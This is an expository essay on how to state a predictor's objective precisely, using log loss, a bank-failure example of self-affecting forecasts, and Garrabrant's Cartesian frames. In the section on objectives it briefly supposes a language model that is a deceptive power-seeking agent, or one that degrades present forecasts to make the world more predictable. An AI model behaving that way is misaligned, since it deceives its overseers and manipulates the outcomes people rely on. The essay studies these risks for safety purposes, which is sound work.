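# Cartesian frames and Cartesian world models for stating a predictor's objective

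## What does it mean to state a predictor's objective?

A predictor is a system that outputs a forecast, usually a probability for each thing that might happen. The forecast is its report, and the event or data it concerns is the outcome. A weather service that forecasts a 30% chance of rain tomorrow is a predictor, and so, on a common view, is a language model. Predictors interest people who work on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend) because a system that only makes forecasts might be safer than one that acts on goals of its own. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes this hope under the name "oracle AI".

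Whether the hope is reasonable depends on the predictor's objective, which is surprisingly hard to state exactly. The usual approach is to divide the world into the predictor and everything else, then define an objective over what lies on either side. Scott Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) and Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger's *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021) give two formal ways to make this division. Both require some background on forecasts, objectives and agents that a newcomer won't have.

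### Reports, outcomes and log loss

Grading a forecast requires a rule that turns the report and the outcome into a number. One such rule is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability reported for the actual outcome. When the weather service reports a 30% chance of rain, its loss is $-\ln 0.30 \approx 1.20$ if it rains and $-\ln 0.70 \approx 0.36$ if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the loss is infinite if the reported probability of the actual outcome was zero. Some writers flip the sign and call the result a logarithmic score, where higher is better. The forecasting site Metaculus grades its users with a score of this kind, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

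The rule's main attraction is that it rewards honesty. Suppose the true chance of rain is $q$ and the service reports $p$. Its expected loss is

$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

and the derivative, $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p = q$. With $q = 0.30$, the honest report has an expected loss of about 0.611, against 0.639 for a report of 0.20 and 0.693 for a report of 0.50. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when the honest forecast is the only one with the best expected score.

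The derivation above holds $q$ fixed while $p$ varies. That is fine for rain, because the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that most work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, usually without mentioning it, though they found it stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by McCarthy. If $q$ changes with $p$, the derivative has an extra term and the argument for honesty no longer holds.

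A language model fits the description of a predictor quite directly. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. That assignment is the report, and the token that in fact comes next is the outcome. During pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, developers adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ so as to approximately minimise

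$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k})\right],$$

where $x_{1:k}$ is the text so far and $x_{k+1}$ the next token, as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) sets out. This is log loss averaged over the training text, though machine learning researchers mostly call it cross-entropy. Developers also use it to measure progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives figures on text that the company kept out of training: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models.

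After pre-training, companies train the model further to turn it into an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the result can still be understood largely as a predictor of what a particular helpful character would write. They leave open whether the underlying model also has some agency beyond producing plausible text. So calling a model a predictor is best justified right after pre-training, and is more of a hypothesis after further training.

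### Three things called an objective

Someone who says that a language model's objective is to predict text could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

A predictor's objective might mean its training loss, the quantity that training reduces. The developers wrote this loss down, so we know what it is, but it describes how the system was produced. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. Its example is a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep water in the bottle. The cap does this, but it runs no search and has no goal. Similarly, once training is over, the model does not use the training loss to compute its next output.

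Or they might mean an aim that the trained system itself pursues. If a trained system searches internally over possible outputs or plans, Hubinger and colleagues call the criterion it uses to choose among them its mesa-objective. Training may instead produce a system that doesn't search, and so has no mesa-objective. If there is one, it need not match the training loss. In their toy example, developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things do equally well in training, but they go to different places in a maze with blue doors and some red objects.

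In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think that language models are plausibly predictive models of the world, which predict the data that some collection process (a "camera") extracts from it. But they first list several things such a model could be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent minimising its cross-entropy loss, an agent maximising its long-run predictive accuracy, and a deceptive agent trying to gain power. The second and third sound nearly alike, but only the third could have a reason to give a worse forecast today if doing so made the world easier to predict later, because the second cares only about its present forecast.

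There is now some evidence that language models contain goals in a fairly literal sense. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model prompts that listed two to four sub-tasks and looked for an internal encoding of the next sub-task before the model began to write it. They found one in the outputs of 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A probe could describe the coming operation in words about 90% of the time, three tokens before the code for that sub-task began. When they transplanted the encoding from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same operation in different code. This looks like good evidence for short-lived goals, in one model, on tasks that the prompt spelled out. Sen Sharma and colleagues also propose that the model keeps recovering the goal from the prompt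 rather than carrying it forward. None of this is much evidence about whether the network has an aim that persists from one prompt to the next, such as keeping its log loss low.

Finally, they may mean the aim that best describes the system's behaviour, whatever is going on inside. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call this the behavioural objective. Identifying it doesn't require inspecting the system's internals, but everything has one. Even a brick behaves exactly as if it were optimising the objective "do what this brick does". The same behaviour can also fit several objectives. Xu and Hubinger note that a thermostat behaves like a device that aims at a certain room temperature, but equally like one that aims at a certain sensor reading or internal state. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add the problem of how finely to specify an objective,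 such as whether a tennis player aims to win a match or to win it by some margin. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the answer depends on the observer's formal model.

Suppose a forecaster only reports the probability of rain. It could aim to minimise its expected log loss, or to report the probability it believes. These are different aims, but they lead to the same report every day because log loss is strictly proper and the forecast doesn't affect the rain. No record of its forecasts, however long, could show which aim it has. Examining its internals might, but there is dispute about what to look for. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that claims about a current language model's beliefs and goals are hard to establish at best, and may at worst have no determinate answer.

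### The Cartesian boundary

The two aims differ when the forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. To describe that situation, we have to say where the predictor ends and the rest of the world begins, but the boundary used in the standard picture of an agent may not exist.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the problem with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can model the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. To choose well, he imagines giving the function different inputs and picks the one that leads to the best result.

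The line between Alexei and his game is a Cartesian boundary, which treats an agent as separate from everything else. The name alludes to Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different substances. Much of the theory of rational agency assumes such a boundary. Demski and Garrabrant's main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers.

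Emmy is inside the world she is trying to affect. She is embedded, which for Demski and Garrabrant involves four things: she has no well-defined channels for input and output, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and change herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Even the idea of choosing becomes awkward. What Emmy will do is one more fact about her world, and if she knows herself well enough she may already know it. Suppose she is certain that she won't take some action $A$, and tries to work out how likely a good result $B$ would be if she did. The usual formula gives

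$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0},$$

which is undefined.

Researchers have since tried to build a theory for Emmy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent as well as its surroundings. These agents therefore predict their own actions as well as their observations. Xu and Hubinger keep the Cartesian boundary, but they write that such boundaries are "part of the map, not the territory". That seems a fair defence as far as it goes, since maps are useful even though they leave things out. But we still have to ask, for a given predictor, whether the map has left out something that matters to its objective.

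The weather service can probably treat tomorrow's rain much as Alexei treats his game, as something separate from itself. A forecaster whose readers act on its reports is in Emmy's position, because the report helps cause the outcome.

### A forecaster and a bank

A small invented example makes this concrete, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. (Banks are a natural choice. Oesterheld and colleagues have an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts a bank run and readers decide from the prediction whether to withdraw their money.)

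A forecaster has to report the probability that a certain bank will fail this month. The report may stay sealed until the month is over, or it may appear in the newspaper. The bank and its depositors make up the forecaster's environment, which is one of four kinds. A sound bank survives whatever the report says. A reassurable bank is in trouble, but a published report below 0.5 would calm its depositors enough to save it; otherwise it fails. A panicky bank fails only if its depositors read a report of 0.5 or more and run. A doomed bank fails regardless. The forecaster knows how likely each kind is, but not which one it faces.

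| Environment | Probability | Report sealed | Published, below 0.5 | Published, 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.05 | survives | survives | survives |
| Reassurable | 0.10 | fails | survives | fails |
| Panicky | 0.65 | survives | survives | fails |
| Doomed | 0.20 | fails | fails | fails |
| Chance of failure | | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The bottom row gives the total probability of the environments in which the bank fails. If the report is sealed, the reassurable bank and the doomed bank fail, which gives 0.30. After a low published report, only the doomed bank fails, and after a high one, every bank fails except the sound one.

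If the forecaster's report is going into the envelope, 0.30 is the obvious answer, and the whole derivation for rain applies. If the report is going into the newspaper, 0.30 is wrong as soon as it appears, because by then the chance of failure is 0.20. A published report of 0.20 would be accurate, and so would one of 0.95. Both are fixed points, meaning reports that are correct once people have reacted to them. One could also defend publishing 0.30 as a description of the chance of failure before the forecaster said anything. Telling the forecaster to predict accurately doesn't determine which of these numbers it should publish, and neither does knowing that its developers trained it with log loss on questions where its reports had no effect.

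### Precise enough to check

We call a statement of a predictor's objective precise enough to check when two people, given the same system and statement, would agree on what evidence counts against it.

The statement "the forecaster's objective is to predict accurately" is inadequate because it doesn't specify which chance of failure the report should match. Suppose the forecaster publishes 0.95 and the bank collapses. One observer takes this as evidence for the statement, since the chance of failure really was 0.95 once the report was published. Another takes it as evidence against, because an accurate predictor would have described the bank as it was before the report, and this one caused a probably healthy bank to fail. The observers can agree on every fact of the case, including the forecaster's inner workings, and still disagree about whether its objective was to predict accurately.

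The statement "the forecaster gives the same number whether its report will be sealed or published" passes the test. If the forecaster gives 0.30 when the report will be sealed and 0.20 when it will be published, both observers will agree that the statement is false. The claim is modest and doesn't explain why the forecaster behaves as it does. The observers disagree about "predict accurately", but they agree about the brick's objective of doing whatever the brick does. That objective fails because nothing the brick did could count against it.

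A statement can meet this standard before anyone can gather the evidence, because the standard is about whether observers agree on what would refute it. Testing the claim that a network searches over possible reports and picks the one with the lowest expected loss might take tools for reading networks that nobody has yet. The claim would still be precise enough to check if both observers could say in advance which internal structure would refute it. The standard also doesn't require the objective measure of goal-directedness that Rajcic and Søgaard think is unavailable. The aim of the tennis player in their example becomes checkable once the statement specifies a margin. For the forecaster, the statement has to specify whether the aim includes the effect of its own report on the bank.

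## What does a Cartesian frame say an agent can control and observe?

To specify whether a forecaster's objective includes the effects of its report, we need an exact way to say which facts an agent can affect. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames provide one. They describe an agent only by its options and define control and observation in terms of those options.

### Options, environments and worlds

A frame begins with a set $W$ of possible worlds. Each world is a description of everything that happens, at whatever level of detail the problem requires. A Cartesian frame over $W$ is then a triple

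$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W.$$

$A$ is the set of the agent's options and $E$ is the set of environments it might face. The evaluation function, written as a dot, maps an option $a$ and an environment $e$ to the resulting world $a \cdot e$. When both sets are finite, one can draw the frame as a matrix with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a world in each cell.

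Garrabrant (2020), in the slides *Cartesian Frames*, illustrates this with an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella ($u$) or not ($n$). The weather is either rain ($r$) or sun ($s$), and the agent has to decide without knowing which:

$$C_1 = \begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \end{array}$$

Here $ur$ is the world in which the agent has an umbrella and it rains, and so on. Call this the uninformed frame.

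The matrix looks like the table of a two-player game, except that its cells contain worlds instead of payoffs. Mathematicians already knew the object as a Chu space, and Garrabrant added the interpretation. In a later paper, also called *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) present it to philosophers as a generalised decision matrix. Decision theorists mostly take a set of acts as given and ask which is best. Garrabrant and his co-authors want to study the acts themselves, including how they change when one describes the world in more or less detail.

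The standard model of an agent, which AIXI also uses, starts with an input channel, an output channel and a clock. Garrabrant wanted to start from choice alone and derive inputs, outputs and time from it. One reason is that an agent's outputs are often hard to identify. Someone writing an email produces finger movements, words and perhaps a quarrel, and it isn't obvious which is the output. We can avoid this question by asking which facts the writer can make true.

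There is also no single correct frame for a set of worlds. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah gives the example of a sports team. We can treat the team as the agent and the pitch and opponents as its environment, or we can treat one player as the agent and include the player's team-mates in the environment. Shah also warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. A frame is useful once somebody has decided to treat part of the world as making a choice, but whether a physical predictor really makes one is a separate question.

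### Control

An event is a set of worlds. The event that the agent has an umbrella, for instance, is $\{ur, us\}$. An agent can ensure an event $S$ if it has an option that leads to a world in $S$ whatever the environment, and it can prevent $S$ if it has an option that leads to a world outside $S$ whatever the environment:

$$\mathrm{Ensure}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A,\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \in S\}$$

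$$\mathrm{Prevent}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \exists a \in A,\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \notin S\}$$

An event is controllable if the agent can both ensure it and prevent it, so $\mathrm{Ctrl}(C) = \mathrm{Ensure}(C) \cap \mathrm{Prevent}(C)$. In the matrix, a controllable event contains every entry of some row and no entry of another.

In the uninformed frame the agent can ensure seven events: the two rows $\{ur, us\}$ and $\{nr, ns\}$, the four events with three worlds, and $W$ itself. Most of these are uninteresting. For example, an agent that can ensure it has an umbrella can also ensure that it has an umbrella or the sun is shining, because the second event includes the first. Requiring that the agent can also prevent the event leaves only the two rows, so the agent controls only whether it has an umbrella.

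Now let the agent learn the weather before it decides. The environments and worlds stay the same, but the agent has two more options. It can carry the umbrella exactly when it rains ($u \leftrightarrow r$) or exactly when the sun shines ($u \leftrightarrow s$):

$$C_2 = \begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \\ u \leftrightarrow r & ur & ns \\ u \leftrightarrow s & nr & us \end{array}$$

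This informed frame has four controllable events: the two from before, plus $\{ur, ns\}$ and $\{nr, us\}$. The agent can now control whether its umbrella matches the weather, but not the weather itself. All four of the agent's options are rows, and the formalism has no separate category for basic actions like $u$ and $n$ or for policies built out of them. One could equally treat matching or not matching the weather as the basic choice.

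Garrabrant's last version adds an environment $m$, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Whatever the agent would have done, the result is the same world, also written $m$:

$$C_3 = \begin{array}{c|ccc} & r & s & m \\ \hline u & ur & us & m \\ n & nr & ns & m \\ u \leftrightarrow r & ur & ns & m \\ u \leftrightarrow s & nr & us & m \end{array}$$

Every row now contains $m$. An event the agent can ensure must include $m$, and an event it can prevent must leave $m$ out, so no event is controllable. The agent can still ensure that it has an umbrella *or* a meteor strikes, but it no longer counts as controlling whether it has an umbrella, because it can't guarantee its own existence.

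This notion of control is very demanding. A single column can rule out control, even if it represents something as rare as a meteor, because a frame does not record how likely each column is. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends frames to several agents and adds a weaker notion, manageability, for what an agent can ensure provided that the others behave in particular ways with certainty $\theta$. That seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by control, but the value of $\theta$ has to come from outside the frame.

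### Observation

Garrabrant's substitute for an input is an event on which the agent can condition its choice. For two options $a_0$ and $a_1$ and an event $S$, consider the policy "if $S$, do $a_0$, and otherwise do $a_1$". An option $a$ carries out this policy if, for every environment $e$,

$$a \cdot e = \begin{cases} a_0 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \in S, \\ a_1 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \notin S. \end{cases}$$

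Garrabrant writes $\mathrm{if}(S, a_0, a_1)$ for the set of options that do so. The event $S$ is observable if this set is never empty, whichever two options we start with:

$$\mathrm{Obs}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \forall a_0, a_1 \in A,\ \exists a \in A,\ a \in \mathrm{if}(S, a_0, a_1)\}$$

In the uninformed frame, the agent can't observe the event that it rains, $\{ur, nr\}$. To do so, it would need an option that copies $u$ in the rain and $n$ in the sun, but the frame has no row with the entries $ur$ and $ns$. The only observable events in this frame are the trivial ones, $\{\}$ and $W$. The informed frame has a row for every combination of an entry from the rain column and an entry from the sun column, including $ur$ with $ns$. The agent can therefore carry out any policy that depends on the weather, so rain is observable.

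An event is observable only if all such policies are available. Shah gives a neural network as an example that comes close to meeting this definition. If we think of the network as choosing its own parameters, its outputs can depend on its inputs in arbitrary ways, so it observes its inputs. This is an idealisation, since a network of fixed size may not be able to compute every function of its inputs.

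If $S$ is observable, so is its complement, because we can swap $a_0$ and $a_1$. If $S$ and $T$ are observable, so is their union. Since $S$ is observable, there is an option $a_2$ that does $a_0$ if $S$ holds and $a_1$ otherwise. Since $T$ is observable, there is also an option $a_3$ that does $a_0$ if $T$ holds and $a_2$ otherwise. So $a_3$ does $a_0$ if either event holds and $a_1$ if neither does. Observables therefore include whatever follows logically from the agent's information, not only the raw data.

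Oddly, the agent in the meteor frame can observe whether the meteor strikes, even though it is never alive to see it. All its options have the same result if the meteor strikes, so it can carry out every conditional policy. An agent with only one option can likewise observe every event. If an agent always carries an umbrella, rain is observable, since the only conditional policy is "if it rains, carry the umbrella, and otherwise carry it". If we give this agent the option of leaving the umbrella at home, without telling it the weather, we get the uninformed frame again, where rain is not observable. Adding an option can therefore make an event unobservable. "Observable" means that the agent's options include every policy that depends on the event, not that the agent knows or perceives the event.

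### No event is both observable and controllable

An event is environment-determined if whether it holds depends only on the environment, not on the agent's choice. The worlds in each column of the matrix are then either all in the event or all outside it. By Garrabrant's lemma, every observable event is environment-determined.

To prove it, suppose that $S$ is observable but some column $e$ is mixed. Then there are options $a_0$ and $a_1$ with $a_0 \cdot e \notin S$ and $a_1 \cdot e \in S$. Because $S$ is observable, some option $a$ carries out the policy "if $S$, do $a_0$, and otherwise do $a_1$". If $a \cdot e$ is in $S$, the policy gives $a \cdot e = a_0 \cdot e$, which is not in $S$. If $a \cdot e$ is not in $S$, the policy gives $a \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e$, which is in $S$. Both cases are contradictory, so no column can be mixed.

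The policy in this proof makes $S$ false if it's true and true if it's false, and Shah compares it to the sentence "this sentence is false". An agent that could affect $S$ while conditioning on $S$ could always set up such a policy. No possible option could carry out this policy, so the problem doesn't depend on which options the agent has.

The main theorem follows quickly. If $E$ is not empty, no event is both controllable and observable. Suppose $S$ were both, and pick any environment $e$. The option that ensures $S$ gives a world in $S$ in that column, and the option that prevents $S$ gives a world outside it. The column is mixed, which contradicts the lemma. (The theorem needs at least one environment. With no columns at all, every condition of the form "for all $e$" holds trivially, and any agent with an option both controls and observes everything.)

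A similar argument applies when the agent can observe and ensure an event $S$, whether or not it can prevent $S$. The option that ensures $S$ puts a world from $S$ in every column. By the lemma, every column then lies wholly inside $S$. The whole matrix therefore lies inside $S$, so $S$ happens whatever the agent and environment do.

The converse of the lemma is false, and the uninformed frame is the counterexample. Rain is environment-determined there, since the umbrella makes no difference to it, but the agent can't condition on it. Nor do controllable and environment-determined events together cover everything:

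| Event | Uninformed frame | Informed frame | Meteor frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | environment-determined, not observable | observable | observable |
| The agent has an umbrella | controllable | controllable | neither controllable nor environment-determined |
| The agent has an umbrella exactly when it rains | neither controllable nor environment-determined | controllable | neither controllable nor environment-determined |

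The bottom row is the most relevant to predictors. In the uninformed frame, the agent's choice affects whether the umbrella matches the weather in both rain and sun. The agent still doesn't control the match, because it doesn't know which choice would produce it. An agent can therefore affect an event in every environment without controlling it, so even if we show that a predictor doesn't control an outcome, the predictor may still affect that outcome.

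The theorem also introduces a notion of time. A frame doesn't represent time explicitly, but an agent can only condition on things that are settled independently of its later decisions, which suggests an order in time. Shah illustrates this with a game of chess in which Alice plays white against Bob. If the rows of the matrix are Alice's strategies for the whole game, she can't observe Bob's first move, because her own first move can't depend on it. Garrabrant's externalising operation transfers part of an agent's choice to the environment. After we externalise Alice's first move, she can observe Bob's first move for the rest of her decisions. Repeating this for each move gives a sequence of frames in which Alice controls less and observes more.

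### Coarsening, collapsing and assuming

Three operations on frames will matter when we come to predictors. The simplest replaces detailed worlds with less detailed ones. Given a function $p : W \to V$ that sends each detailed world to a coarser description, we apply $p$ to every cell of the matrix and leave the rows and columns alone. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of someone choosing a snack. The environment determines which fruit is available, orange ($o$) or apple ($a$), and whether there is also chocolate ($c$). The agent can ask for chocolate or not. If we care only about enjoyment, and the agent enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3, the frame changes as follows:

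$$\begin{array}{c|cccc} & O & A & OC & AC \\ \hline \text{ask} & o & a & c & c \\ \text{don't ask} & o & a & o & a \end{array} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{array}{c|cccc} & O & A & OC & AC \\ \hline \text{ask} & 2 & 2 & 3 & 3 \\ \text{don't ask} & 2 & 2 & 2 & 2 \end{array}$$

Coarsening doesn't change whether an event is controllable or environment-determined, as long as the coarser worlds can still express the event. A cell belongs to the event after coarsening exactly when it did before, so each row and column passes or fails the same tests. Observability, however, depends partly on how much detail the worlds include. Suppose we add to the informed frame a record of whether the agent looked out of the window, and it looks only when it intends to match its umbrella to the weather or to mismatch it. To observe rain, it would need a single option that gives the same world as carrying the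 umbrella without looking when it rains, and the same world as leaving it at home without looking when the sun shines. It has no such option, so rain is no longer observable. Rain becomes observable again once we drop the record of looking.

In the coarsened snack frame, the two columns without chocolate are now identical, and so are the two with it. Collapsing a frame means merging identical columns and identical rows. The full name is biextensional collapse. Formally, we treat $a_0$ and $a_1$ as the same option if $a_0 \cdot e = a_1 \cdot e$ for every $e$, and likewise treat two environments as the same if they give the same world for every option. The snack frame shrinks to two columns, one for fruit only and one for fruit and chocolate:

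$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{fruit} & \text{fruit and chocolate} \\ \hline \text{ask} & 2 & 3 \\ \text{don't ask} & 2 & 2 \end{array}$$

Garrabrant and colleagues generally treat two frames as equivalent if they collapse to the same matrix, up to relabelling the rows and columns, because duplicate rows and columns make no difference to what the agent can bring about. The choice of $W$ therefore matters a lot. If a predictor could compute the same report in two ways, and the worlds don't record which one it used, the two ways count as one option. Anyone who cares about the predictor's reasoning has to include it in the worlds.

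The last operation, assuming, deletes every column outside a chosen subset $F$ of the environments. In the meteor frame, assuming that no meteor strikes leaves the four rows and two columns of the informed frame, and the agent again controls whether it has an umbrella. Deleting columns never makes a controllable event uncontrollable or an observable event unobservable, because the definitions require something to hold in every environment and there are fewer environments left. Assumptions therefore make agents look more capable, and a claim about what an agent controls under an assumption may not hold if the assumption is false. If we also assume that it rains, only one column remains and the agent can "ensure" rain, because rain is inevitable.

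### A frame has no probabilities or preferences

Nothing so far has said what the agent will do, or what it should do. Garrabrant and colleagues have another example in which this is easy to see. A driver can take the seaside road or the highway, and the entries record how much she likes each result:

$$\begin{array}{c|ccc} & \text{rain} & \text{cloud} & \text{sun} \\ \hline \text{seaside} & 1 & 5 & 7 \\ \text{highway} & 5 & 5 & 5 \end{array}$$

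If the probabilities of rain and sun are $p_r$ and $p_s$, the seaside road's advantage in expected value is $2p_s - 4p_r$, so it is better on average exactly when sun is more than twice as likely as rain. The matrix doesn't contain these probabilities, and we can't recover them by giving every column equal weight. Splitting the sun column into sun with a breeze and sun without would add a duplicate column and leave the driver's options unchanged, but equal weighting would then lower the probability of rain from a third to a quarter.

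The driver's preferences aren't part of the general definition either. They appear in this matrix only because its "worlds" are numbers. With ordinary worlds we would need a utility function $U : W \to \mathbb{R}$, and applying it to each cell is another case of coarsening, so Garrabrant and colleagues expect utilities to be fairly easy to add. They leave to future work how a probability measure over environments would interact with the rest of the theory, and note that without one the framework can't express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility.

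The same gap affects the weather service of the previous section. To state the aim of minimising expected log loss, we have to add the loss function to its frame, along with a probability for each column so that we can take the expectation. Log loss is a function from worlds to numbers, provided that each world records both the report and the weather.

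## Can a Cartesian frame say that a prediction does not affect its outcome?

We can write the bank example as a frame. The forecaster's options are the reports it could give, and to keep the matrix small we allow only 0.20, 0.30 and 0.95. The environments are the four kinds of bank. Each world records both the report and what happens to the bank, so $20S$ is the world in which the forecaster reports 0.20 and the bank survives, and $95F$ is the world in which it reports 0.95 and the bank fails. If the newspaper publishes the report, the frame is

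$$C_{\text{pub}} = \begin{array}{c|cccc} & \text{sound} & \text{reassurable} & \text{panicky} & \text{doomed} \\ \hline 0.20 & 20S & 20S & 20S & 20F \\ 0.30 & 30S & 30S & 30S & 30F \\ 0.95 & 95S & 95F & 95F & 95F \end{array}$$

and if the report stays in its envelope, the frame is

$$C_{\text{seal}} = \begin{array}{c|cccc} & \text{sound} & \text{reassurable} & \text{panicky} & \text{doomed} \\ \hline 0.20 & 20S & 20F & 20S & 20F \\ 0.30 & 30S & 30F & 30S & 30F \\ 0.95 & 95S & 95F & 95S & 95F \end{array}$$

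The outcome we care about is the event that the bank fails, $\{20F, 30F, 95F\}$, which we call $F$.

### Influence without control

The condition that the forecaster doesn't control $F$ can't express "the prediction does not affect the outcome", because it holds in both the published frame and the sealed frame. In the published frame, the forecaster could ensure failure only if there were a row in which the bank always fails, but a sound bank survives every report. To prevent failure, it would need a row in which the bank always survives, but a doomed bank fails after every report. Failure is uncontrollable in the sealed frame for the same reasons.

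The published report still has a large effect in the example, where publishing 0.95 instead of 0.20 raises the probability of failure from 0.20 to 0.95. That increase of 0.75 is the probability that the bank is either reassurable (0.10) or panicky (0.65). $F$ would remain uncontrollable even if sound and doomed banks each had a probability of one in a million, although the report would then almost always determine whether the bank failed.

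Rohin Shah gives an example of the same gap in the Alignment Newsletter. He treats the atmosphere as an agent that "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if the atmosphere traps sunlight and the ice melts, neutral if only one of these happens, and cool if neither does. The atmosphere's choice changes the temperature whatever the ice does, but the atmosphere controls no event.

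Now assume that the bank is either reassurable or panicky, which deletes the other two columns:

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{reassurable} & \text{panicky} \\ \hline 0.20 & 20S & 20S \\ 0.30 & 30S & 30S \\ 0.95 & 95F & 95F \end{array}$$

Under this assumption, reporting 0.95 ensures failure and reporting 0.20 prevents it, so failure is controllable. The assumption holds with probability 0.75. Without it, failure is not controllable, and an auditor who took that as proof of harmlessness would approve a forecaster whose report determines whether three out of four banks fail.

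### Outcomes that only the environment determines

A better condition is that $F$ be environment-determined, meaning that within each column the bank either fails in every row or survives in every row. The sealed frame meets this condition, but the published frame doesn't, because in its reassurable and panicky columns the bank fails in some rows and survives in others.

This condition is equivalent to requiring that the forecaster have no control over failure under any assumption that leaves at least one environment. If some column is mixed, we can assume that the environment is that column, and then the forecaster controls failure because one row ensures it and another prevents it. Conversely, if the forecaster controls failure under some such assumption, one row gives failure in every remaining column and another gives survival in every remaining column, so all of those columns are mixed.

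We can also put the point in terms of probability. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over the environments, and let $P_a(F)$ be the total probability of the environments in which the bank fails after report $a$. An unmixed column contributes the same amount to $P_a(F)$ whatever $a$ is. For any two reports $a$ and $b$, therefore,

$$|P_a(F) - P_b(F)| \le P(M),$$

where $M$ is the set of mixed columns. In the published frame $P(M) = 0.75$, and the reports 0.20 and 0.95 reach the bound. In the sealed frame $M$ is empty, so the chance of failure is the same for every report, whatever probabilities we give the four kinds of bank. That is the assumption behind the argument that log loss rewards honesty, which held the true probability $q$ fixed while the report $p$ varied. (The inequality requires that the probabilities of the columns not depend on the row. This could be false if, say, the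 depositors had a copy of the forecaster and ran it in advance.)

Failure is not necessarily environment-determined just because its overall chance stays the same whichever report is published. Suppose there were also contrarian banks, whose directors gamble and fail after a reassuring published report but behave prudently and survive after an alarming one. If contrarian banks were as common as reassurable and panicky banks together, banks would fail equally often after either report. The report would still determine which banks failed, but someone who compared only the failure rates would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

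The condition is also very strict, because a single improbable column can violate it, just as the meteor was enough to remove control over the umbrella. Suppose there is a small chance that somebody opens the envelope and prints the report. We then need extra columns for leaked reports, two of which are mixed, so failure is no longer environment-determined. The inequality is useful here because it limits how large the effect can be. If the chance of a leak is 0.001 for every kind of bank, the choice of report can shift the chance of failure by at most 0.00075. Somebody will presumably read a real predictor's reports at some point, so a small bound of this kind seems a more realistic aim than zero.

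The condition also compares the available reports only with one another. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "committing" when an agent restricts itself to a subset of its options, which deletes the other rows. Suppose the forecaster commits to publishing only reports below 0.5. The rows for 0.20 and 0.30 remain, no column is mixed, and failure is environment-determined. But publication still saves the reassurable bank, which would have failed if the report had stayed sealed. To count this as an effect, we have to add a row for publishing nothing. The reassurable bank fails in that row, so its column becomes mixed. To claim that a prediction doesn't affect its outcome, we therefore have to specify the alternatives, including whether publishing nothing is one of them.

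### A predictor may be unable to observe an outcome it doesn't affect

In the sealed frame, the forecaster doesn't affect whether the bank fails and can't observe it. To observe it, the forecaster would need an option for every policy that assigns one report to failure and one to survival. With three possible reports there are nine such policies, including the three that give the same report either way. The frame lacks, for example, the policy of reporting 0.95 if the bank fails and 0.20 if it survives, whose row would be $20S, 95F, 20S, 95F$. If the forecaster had all nine options, forecasting would be trivial. The environment-determined condition rules out an effect of the report on the bank but implies nothing about how much the forecaster knows, so a forecaster that seals random guesses also satisfies it.

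More information could make failure observable when the report is sealed, but no amount of information could when the newspaper publishes it, because only environment-determined events are observable. Even a forecaster that knew everything about a panicky bank and its depositors could not carry out the policy of publishing 0.95 if the bank survives and 0.20 if it fails.

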